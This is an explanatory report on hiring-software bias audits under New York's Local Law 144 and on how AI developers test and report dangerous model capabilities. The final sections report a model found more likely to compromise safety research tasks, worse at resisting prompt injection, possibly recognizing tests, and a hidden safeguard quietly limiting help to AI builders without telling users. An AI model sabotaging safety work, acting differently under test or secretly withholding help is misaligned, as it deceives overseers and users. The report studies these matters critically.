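Some of the 116 audits also repeated one another. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools, and the researchers found identical numbers in them that probably came from the same analyses. They call these "silent duplicates" because the reports did not explain the repetition. All of them appeared in audits by DCI. Pooling may be an innocent explanation, but a job seeker who compares two of these employers could be looking at the same applicants twice. The repetition also means that the 53% and the 54% rest on less independent evidence than 116 audits would suggest, and that both figures depend heavily on one auditor's practices.

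Old results often disappeared because employers and auditors posted the new year's report at the same web address as the last one, overwriting it. The rules allow this because they require a summary of only the most recent audit. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had saved it. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to contain no new evidence, only data from the same period as the year before.

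Most of the audits (86%) also omitted the legally required date when the employer began using the tool. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Even so, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version gave no group sizes. One auditor awarded a "pass" on various standards even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had awarded a "fail".

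### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. Auditors cannot guess this information, so they exclude these applicants from the rates and report their number. In the sample, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues asked how far the unknown applicants could move each ratio. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that a further *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's rate would be lowest if all *x* belonged to it and the tool had rejected every one of them. It would be highest if all *x* belonged to it and the tool had selected every one:

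*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends of the range by the rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio. Suppose group A has a selection rate of 0.5, and the tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants from group B. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.90. With 50 unknown applicants, group B's rate could be as low as 45 ÷ 150, or 0.30, which makes the ratio 0.60. It could also be as high as 95 ÷ 150, or 0.63, which makes the ratio 1.27 and means the tool favored group B. A reader who sees 0.90 and 50 unknown applicants can't tell whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, or even which group it favors.

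These bounds hold group A's rate fixed, so they are not quite the widest possible. If group A also had 100 known applicants, and the unknown people were 38 rejected members of group B and 12 selected members of group A, the ratio would be 0.59. The researchers describe the bounds as a demonstration and acknowledge that the missing people probably do not all belong to one group.

Across the published audits, 70% of the lower bounds fell below 0.8. The share dropped to 28% when the researchers made the milder assumption that unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as known ones. Under the extreme assumption, the lower bound is the reported ratio divided by 1 + *x*/*n*, where *x* is the number of unknown applicants and *n* is the size of the group, so a small group has a very wide range. Under the proportional assumption, the divisor is 1 + *x*/*N*, where *N* is the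 number of known applicants across all groups, so every group's ratio shrinks by the same modest factor.

The city's example of a selection tool includes 250 people of unknown race or sex, enough to show the difference. The lower bounds below are calculated from the example's figures.

| Group | Known applicants | Reported ratio | Lower bound if all 250 belong to the group | Lower bound if the 250 divide proportionally |
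|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Black | 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Native American | 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

All three groups fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, but Asian applicants stay above it under the proportional one. Under that assumption, a reported ratio of 0.90 drops below 0.8 only if there are more than an eighth as many unknown applicants as known ones.

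Both percentages assume that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group, which is very unlikely, so neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased. The researchers prefer this extreme assumption to the proportional one partly because their reading of other work suggests that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who disclose it. Their case is strongest for audits with a lot of missing data. In the Harver summary, the rows for sex add up to 283,256 people and the rows for race to 157,198, a gap of 126,058. The summary reports a ratio of 0.91 for Asian applicants, and it colors ratios above 0.9 green, for "No Evidence of Bias". If the race of the 126,058 people is simply unknown, that ratio could be as low as 0.51 under proportional division and 0.29 under the extreme assumption.

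Publishing one more number would narrow these bounds with little extra effort. The employer in the example may not know the race of 50 applicants, but it does know how many of them its tool selected. If the tool selected 24, the bounds would narrow from 0.60–1.27 to 0.71–1.11. New York doesn't require auditors to publish that number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

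### What a low ratio shows

A low impact ratio shows that a tool selected one group less often than another in a particular set of records, but not whether chance could explain the gap. If a tool selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but the difference is two people and could easily be chance. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90 and satisfies the four-fifths rule, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

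A ratio also doesn't show why the gap exists. One tool might reject applicants who lack a license the job legally requires, while another might mark people down for time out of work that has no bearing on the job. Both could produce the same ratio. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. A bias audit contains no information on that question. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 without measuring anything the job requires.

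Disparate impact law covers practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended it, and treats a statistical gap as the start of a case. Knappenberger (2026) sets out the usual steps in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The worker shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity, and the employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. To win, the worker must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A published ratio of 0.6 might help a worker with the first step if the records behind it came mostly from that employer.

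A high ratio is weak evidence of fairness for much the same reasons. It may be based on pooled records, a median cutoff that the employer never uses, or a small part of the applicant pool. It also covers only race and sex, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could still have high ratios.

The federal government is dismantling the guidelines that the four-fifths rule comes from. Knappenberger reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. According to National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports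 that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Rescission would not change the calculation in New York, because the city wrote the impact ratio into its own rules and never adopted the 0.8 threshold. In July, after a 2–1 vote of its commissioners, the EEOC (2026) separately proposed to abolish the EEO-1 form. Seyfarth, a law firm, describes the vote as only the beginning of the process. Abolishing the form could cause more difficulty, because the city's rule uses the racial and sex categories that employers must report on it. The city would probably have to write its own list.

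## Bias audits that hiring-software vendors commission

Local Law 144 puts the duty to audit on employers, but a software vendor that already has an audit can show it to every prospective customer. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found 19 published audits connected with the law, five of which came from vendors.

Vendors also commissioned audits before the law existed. Two from 2020, of HireVue and pymetrics, left unusually good records of what the auditors examined and what they agreed to exclude.

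### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's video interviews. The complaint, *In re HireVue*, accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance. In spring 2020 HireVue commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) suggested that HireVue may have done so partly for damage control.

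ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers fairness and bias in one use of one HireVue product, the ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds using a client's sales figures or performance reviews.

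HireVue supplied documents and made its staff available. ORCAA also interviewed a HireVue client, an AI fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and asked each how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue then reviewed the answers together and decided which concerns were most pressing.

ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its public report gives no selection rates or impact ratios for any group, so readers can't check that conclusion. The report also doesn't disclose the fee or whether HireVue could edit the text. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes were complete.

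HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. But these candidates now received an automatic score instead of a human review, and ORCAA's report has no figures on how they scored.

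HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a January press release that quoted the "work as advertised" line and called the case ORCAA had studied "representative". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases teach more. Studying a hard case is a good way to find problems, but it doesn't show how the rest of HireVue's products perform. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a report for human resources managers, repeated "representative", though it added that the audit was not comprehensive.

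ORCAA anticipates some of this criticism in its report. It notes that most companies never commission an independent audit, and it treats HireVue's decision to do so as evidence that the company cares about fairness. That may be true, but the decision is not evidence about HireVue's scores. ORCAA argues more convincingly that an auditor can at least compare documented software with its documentation, whereas many hiring processes rely on individual judgments that leave little to examine.

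### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

pymetrics sold a set of 12 games. An employer's best staff played them, software learned how their play differed from other people's, and the employer then received recommendations of applicants who played in a similar way. The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule. In summer 2020 four computer scientists from Northeastern University tested that promise, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the result.

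They asked five questions:

- Does the code test for adverse impact in the way the company's documents describe?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client's faulty or rigged data get a biased model past the test?
- Could a careless or malicious employee do so?
- Do any assumptions made in preparing the data make the test misleading?

pymetrics gave the team its source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, the working files in which its data scientists build models. One was blank and seven came from real clients. pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random, and one came with its full data. The auditors kept their planned tests secret from the company. At the end they watched a pymetrics data scientist build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use.

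pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the team delivered its findings. The contract let the auditors publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem, and it gave them the final say over the text. The lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract, the budget and the final report online, with one section of the report blacked out because it described proprietary technology.

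The code did what pymetrics said it did. The models didn't use race or sex as inputs, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the test by manipulating a client's data. However, they found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the test and releasing a model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

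The company planned to distribute the auditors' report to its clients. Four of its employees also co-authored the academic paper with the four auditors. The paper opens with the remark that few companies have built fair software and then put it through an independent audit, which flatters the company that paid for this one. According to the paper, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

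A skeptic could object to both the payment and the shared authorship. Wilson and colleagues reply that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and universities would be asking graduate students to work for free. Their contract addresses the concern about payment better than the concern about authorship.

The agreed scope is a more serious limitation. The team promised in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black men or Asian women. It also did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters in a job. The auditors' reasons are fair: regulators proposed the rule, and computer scientists aren't qualified to validate psychological tests. But an employer could not learn from the audit whether the games pick good workers. The test used past players from pymetrics' database, with equal numbers from each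 group, and a client's real applicants might fare differently.

### The same product in 2025

Harver now sells the pymetrics games as its Soft Skills Platform, which BABL AI audited in July 2025. *Understanding Your Assessment*, the pymetrics summary that Standard Chartered posted, includes the auditor's full report.

Harver ran the tests itself on records from 2024, and its auditor, BABL AI, inspected samples of the data, watched selected steps and interviewed staff. Accountants call this an attestation engagement. The criteria come from *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* by Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), who derived them from the law and their own experience of auditing. Harver met all of them. An impact ratio below 0.8 would not have meant an automatic fail, because the criteria require only that the vendor justify it.

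Harver counted applicants as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile, the default cut-off for a "Recommend". Customers can move that cut-off, and the software also has a "Highly Recommend" tier that the published figures don't cover. In 2020 pymetrics was testing its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles.

The auditor's report also shows that Harver did not know the race of 317,513 of its 474,711 applicants, or 67%. That is two and a half times as much missing data as a reader could calculate from the summary's tables.

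BABL AI wrote that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'". According to the cover note, a few pages earlier in the same document, the audit's findings ensure "our tools are fair and unbiased". A job applicant is more likely to read the cover note. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the auditing field, warned that such claims can make harm worse and are hard to verify while auditors have no widely used standards.

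### What auditors said about getting the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on Local Law 144 audits between July 2023 and January 2024. Even when an employer orders the audit, the vendor often holds the data. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying with the law and said they had to be aggressive to get the records. Two others said they could not get necessary data because of non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients.

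Some clients were "frugal" with data until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access. Checking bad results thoroughly is sensible, but a client that checks only bad results will find only the errors that make it look worse than it is.

The city's guidance gives little direction on how to choose the records. One auditor told the researchers that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that their own firm would never do it. The interviews don't establish that anyone has done this, but a reader of the published summary would have no way to notice if someone had.

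Auditors also said that colleagues still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. BABL AI's criteria for the Harver audit allowed inferred data if the vendor could justify the method. In the worst case Groves and colleagues heard about, a client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. Some employers had treated another of their own departments as the independent auditor.

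The researchers invited 42 people and interviewed only those who agreed to talk, so we can't infer from their accounts how common any of this is. Auditors also have an interest in blaming vendors. Still, the complaint about access is consistent with the law, which requires nothing of the vendor.

### Evidence obtained in court: *Mobley v. Workday*

A vendor that commissions an audit can leave certain questions out of it. But in a lawsuit, the vendor's opponents choose what to ask, and a judge can order the vendor to hand over documents. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others. In May 2025 a federal court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join in a claim under federal age discrimination law (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). More than 15,000 have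 done so.

The plaintiffs have nevertheless struggled to get evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 29, 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own that data, so the court concluded that Workday lacked the control over it that the rules require (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

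Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to a PYMNTS summary of an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright. But a New York bias audit does not require information about age, so records collected for such an audit may be of little use in an age discrimination case.

The plaintiffs caused some of the delay. In another order, the District Court said that their lawyers appeared not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, whole volumes of documents for months after receiving them.

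On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to reject wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened most of that group's members. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. Workday says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

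The last argument would be strong if the two sets of employers were otherwise similar, but the comparison uses applicants' reports rather than hiring records. The other arguments partly reflect what the plaintiffs could not obtain. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and the hearing on both requests is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

A cooperative vendor can give an auditor far better access than a court will compel a hostile one to give. Northeastern's team read pymetrics' source code within months of signing a contract. More than three years after Mobley sued, his lawyers are still arguing over who was scored. But they can challenge anything they choose, whereas Northeastern's team could not challenge the four-fifths rule.

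Workday also describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Similarly, HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) directs candidates who want to question a decision to the employer, on the grounds that the employer configures the platform and makes the final choice. If that is right, a vendor's audit of its default settings can't show that those decisions are unbiased either.

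### What a narrow audit is good for

A narrow audit can be excellent evidence for a claim of the same scope. Northeastern's audit is the most convincing of the three because pymetrics had made a specific promise about its software, and the auditors could read the code and try to make the software fail.

| Audit | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HireVue, 2020 | HireVue had procedures for finding and reducing group differences in one kind of assessment | How large the differences were, and whether other products had them |
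| pymetrics, 2020 | The standard software tested models against the four-fifths rule, and staff had to document and review each one before release | Whether the games predict good work, and how a given client's applicants fared |
| Harver, 2025 | At the default cut-off, the larger groups' selection rates were within 10% of the highest, among applicants whose race or sex Harver knew | The other 67% whose race was unknown, and any other cut-off |

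Such audits can also improve a product. If ORCAA had not asked how the assessments could fail, HireVue might not have noticed the difference in how often its software sent candidates to a human reviewer. ORCAA's interviews also raised the question of who refuses to take an automated interview. HireVue could study people who gave up partway through, but it had no data on those who never started, and they have no scores to compare.

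An employer choosing software can learn more from a vendor's audit by checking whether it matches how the employer plans to use the software. If the employer intends to interview only applicants whom Harver's software marks "Highly Recommend", the figures for the 50th percentile don't measure bias at the cut-off it would use. Harver already has the scores, so the employer could ask it to repeat the calculation at the higher cut-off and have the auditor check the result.

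## How AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities

To assess the chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, each developer picks tasks it can run safely and uses the scores to support a claim about the real harm. No developer can measure that chance directly by asking people to make a weapon, and there is no formula for it like the one New York's rules give auditors for calculating an impact ratio.

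### One biology test of OpenAI's o3

Before releasing its o3 model in April 2025, OpenAI considered the risk that a novice could make a known biological weapon with the model's help. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice do that.

OpenAI reported scores on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. One was an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the nonprofit SecureBio asks what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Novices usually lack an experienced colleague who can answer such questions, so the test is a sensible proxy for how much a model could help them. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. A model with a low score could still be dangerous if it is good at planning the project.

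When OpenAI had o3 choose a single answer from a list, it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, suggesting no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, where a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI wrote its report before SecureBio published its recommendation, so it was hardly hiding anything, but readers of the report would still have missed the improvement.

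OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High threshold, though it warned that its models were "on the cusp" of it. On three of the four tests, o3 matched or beat human experts, and OpenAI noted that the fourth was losing its ability to measure improvement. OpenAI didn't explain what scores would have put o3 above the threshold, so someone could have used these results to argue that o3 had crossed it.

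### What a failed test can establish

Suppose a model attempts 20 hacking tasks and fails them all. A model that succeeds at 14% of such tasks would fail 20 in a row about one time in 20, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only success rates above 14%. To rule out rates above 1%, it would need 299 failures in a row. These calculations also assume that the tasks are a random sample of what an attacker would face, but the developer wrote or selected them.

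Attackers can also try more than once. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65). At 14% per attempt, the chance is 78%. A model that scores 0 out of 20 could therefore still be one that usually succeeds within ten attempts.

The calculation assumes each attempt is independent. If a model always succeeds at one task in ten and always fails the other nine, repeated attempts won't raise its score. Repeated attempts also help attackers only if they can tell which one succeeded. A hacker can run ten pieces of attack code and see which one works, but someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may need weeks to check each one. A single-attempt score is therefore likely to understate hacking risk more than biological risk.

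Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected cases in which choices about testing, such as how many attempts to allow, changed the results. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic were allowing one attempt on their own tests of this kind. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it to pass far more often.

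Elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance, matters as much as the number of attempts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, got Claude Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models, though Anthropic said that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

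Meta's case is more extreme. When other researchers repeated some of its cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts Meta's conclusion that its model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked". They show how large the gap can be, but outsiders can't use what the companies publish to work out how large it usually is.

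### Scores without an argument

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published scores and conclusions without the reasoning that connects them, which better elicitation would not have fixed. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models did not do well enough to count as dangerous on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without using the internet. Readers need to know what score would count as dangerous if 70% does not.

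In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 together with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. It said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold for them. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones had determined its conclusions. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was below the danger threshold.

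When Anthropic released an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, it also described one biology test as saturated and no longer considered it valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models didn't mention this and said only that they were below the threshold. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but it didn't report how many Opus 4 broke into, though Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into two.

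Other reports also often omitted developers' assumptions about how tests relate to real harm. Staufer and colleagues found that eight of the 20 evaluation reports they examined did not discuss assumptions at all.

Readers who replied to Stein-Perlman raised reasonable objections. One asked who gets to decide what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended high thresholds because the tests don't require a model to remember a long project or learn as it goes. A model could therefore beat experts on them and still be of little practical use. That may well be right, but a developer that holds this view can say so and name a threshold, which is most of what Stein-Perlman asked for. The same reader still couldn't see why Anthropic considered only one of its two models dangerous.

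Stein-Perlman also had doubts about how much any of this mattered, and didn't expect test results to change companies' decisions much in practice.

### Three reports against the STREAM checklist

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues made a more systematic comparison of the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover whether a report gives outside experts enough information to judge a test, not the quality of the test itself. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

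| What STREAM covers | What the three reports contained |
|---|---|
| The harm a test relates to, with a sample question | No report printed a sample question |
| How the developer built and scored the test | OpenAI clearly explained its changes to one test, but not the effect of its easier virology format |
| Elicitation | No report gave full details |
| Scores and their uncertainty | Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test |
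| Comparison with people | OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test; Google DeepMind did not |
| Conclusions, and what would overturn them | No report gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong |

The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company did some things that the others didn't, and together they at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so they could improve a good deal by copying one another.

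Comparing models with people made the most difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had compared it only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than those models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison, but the overall picture is still more worrying than the original chart.

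All three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and nobody had told them they would be marked on it. However, the researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other developers had published nothing, or too little to compare.

### Why developers withhold details

Developers have two good reasons to keep test questions private. The questions could help people make weapons, and publishing them online could lead to contamination, where the questions end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, to avoid contamination, OpenAI built a private hacking test from recently disclosed software flaws. During the test, its model GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Publishing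 the full record before those flaws were fixed would have helped other hackers exploit them.

These reasons justify withholding questions and answers, but they are much less convincing for withholding the number of attempts, the human experts' average score or the result that would change the developer's mind, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. As a compromise on the questions, Reed and colleagues propose that the developer print one example with the hazardous parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done before. STREAM also gives developers credit for sensitive details they withhold if a third party confirms them.

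### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

During 2025 the leading developers became less willing to claim that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic said in May that Opus 4 might have them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives told Axios in June that they expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. By the end of August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also acknowledged that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies now argued that the models were safe to release because safeguards would stop people from misusing them.

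Testing the two claims takes different evidence.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | How weak testing makes the model look safe |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | Skilled people with good tools and many attempts couldn't get it to succeed | Poor elicitation |
| Users can't make it do it | Skilled attackers couldn't get past the safeguards, which run wherever people can use the model | Attackers with little time or skill |
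| Nobody can steal it | The company's security would stop the kinds of thieves it is worried about | A definition of "thieves" that leaves out the difficult ones |

The last row matters because someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards. Anthropic's security standard in 2025 made an exception for employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that run its models, so the company could meet the standard and still be open to theft by those employees.

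A safeguard also has to work nearly every time. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, a user who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent and the company doesn't ban the user first. But one answer would rarely be enough to make a weapon. Someone who needed ten would have to send about 1,000 requests on average, which gives the company many more chances to notice. An outsider judging the safeguard would need to know both how often the filter fails and how quickly the company reacts.

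Even when a model has safeguards, its developer still needs capability tests to know how much harm the safeguards are preventing. The developer measures the model's capabilities with the safeguards off and the protection they provide with them on. Good results from one test can't make up for doing the other badly.

### Model reports in late 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities, the level above High, in a model it was testing. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. On September 3 the company released the model, GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

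When a company says its model is dangerous, it also advertises the model, since one that can break into well-defended systems is probably an excellent programmer. The admission may still make the company seem more believable than one that denies the danger. Evidence about the model's protections is more important. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attack code, so the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

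For some models, Google still makes the older kind of claim, that the model has not reached a dangerous level of capability. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for hacking but not the "critical capability level" above it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's policy, explains that these levels are the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further precautions.

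Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, that it did not meet CB-2. The company therefore relies on safeguards against the first danger and on the model's limited capabilities against the second. In the same report it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", which shows that developers sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions.

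Elicitation, or getting a model to show its full capabilities, remains difficult. In one automated biology test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens (units of text), which then cost about $50. A well-funded group of weapon makers, the kind CB-2 covers, could spend far more.

In November Anthropic released the next version as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, and Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

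Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a biology and chemistry exercise. Teams had 16 hours and the help of Mythos 5.2 to work on a problem about either rare earths or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with an estimate of 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's advice.

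Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't meet CB-2, but objects that Anthropic never said what higher number would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman had made the same objection 17 months earlier. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model rather than the model itself, and a real group would have time to fix those problems.

The missing number may be partly deliberate. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier Anthropic report, the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on fixed thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This can include evidence that a single score would miss, but outsiders cannot as easily tell whether the company has applied it consistently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a partly redacted document from August, also revised the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research.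 It lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### Simula's review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 report

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's June 2026 report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and compared it with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports from OpenAI and Google. It did not test any models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results because those results depend on Anthropic's private test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers.

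The reviewers' sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported Mythos 5's setbacks quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. That increase is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 7% would matter more than one from 0.1% to 0.7%. The model had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. It credits Anthropic with giving more information than its rivals about contamination, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details.

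Simula also objected to a hidden safeguard that made the model less helpful to people building advanced AI models. Anthropic did not tell these users when the safeguard was active. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, drew attention to the passage a day after the report came out. The next day, Anthropic changed how the safeguard behaved and rewrote its description, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Such a safeguard could mislead outside testers as well as customers, because a low score on AI research tasks might reflect the safeguard rather than the model's ability.

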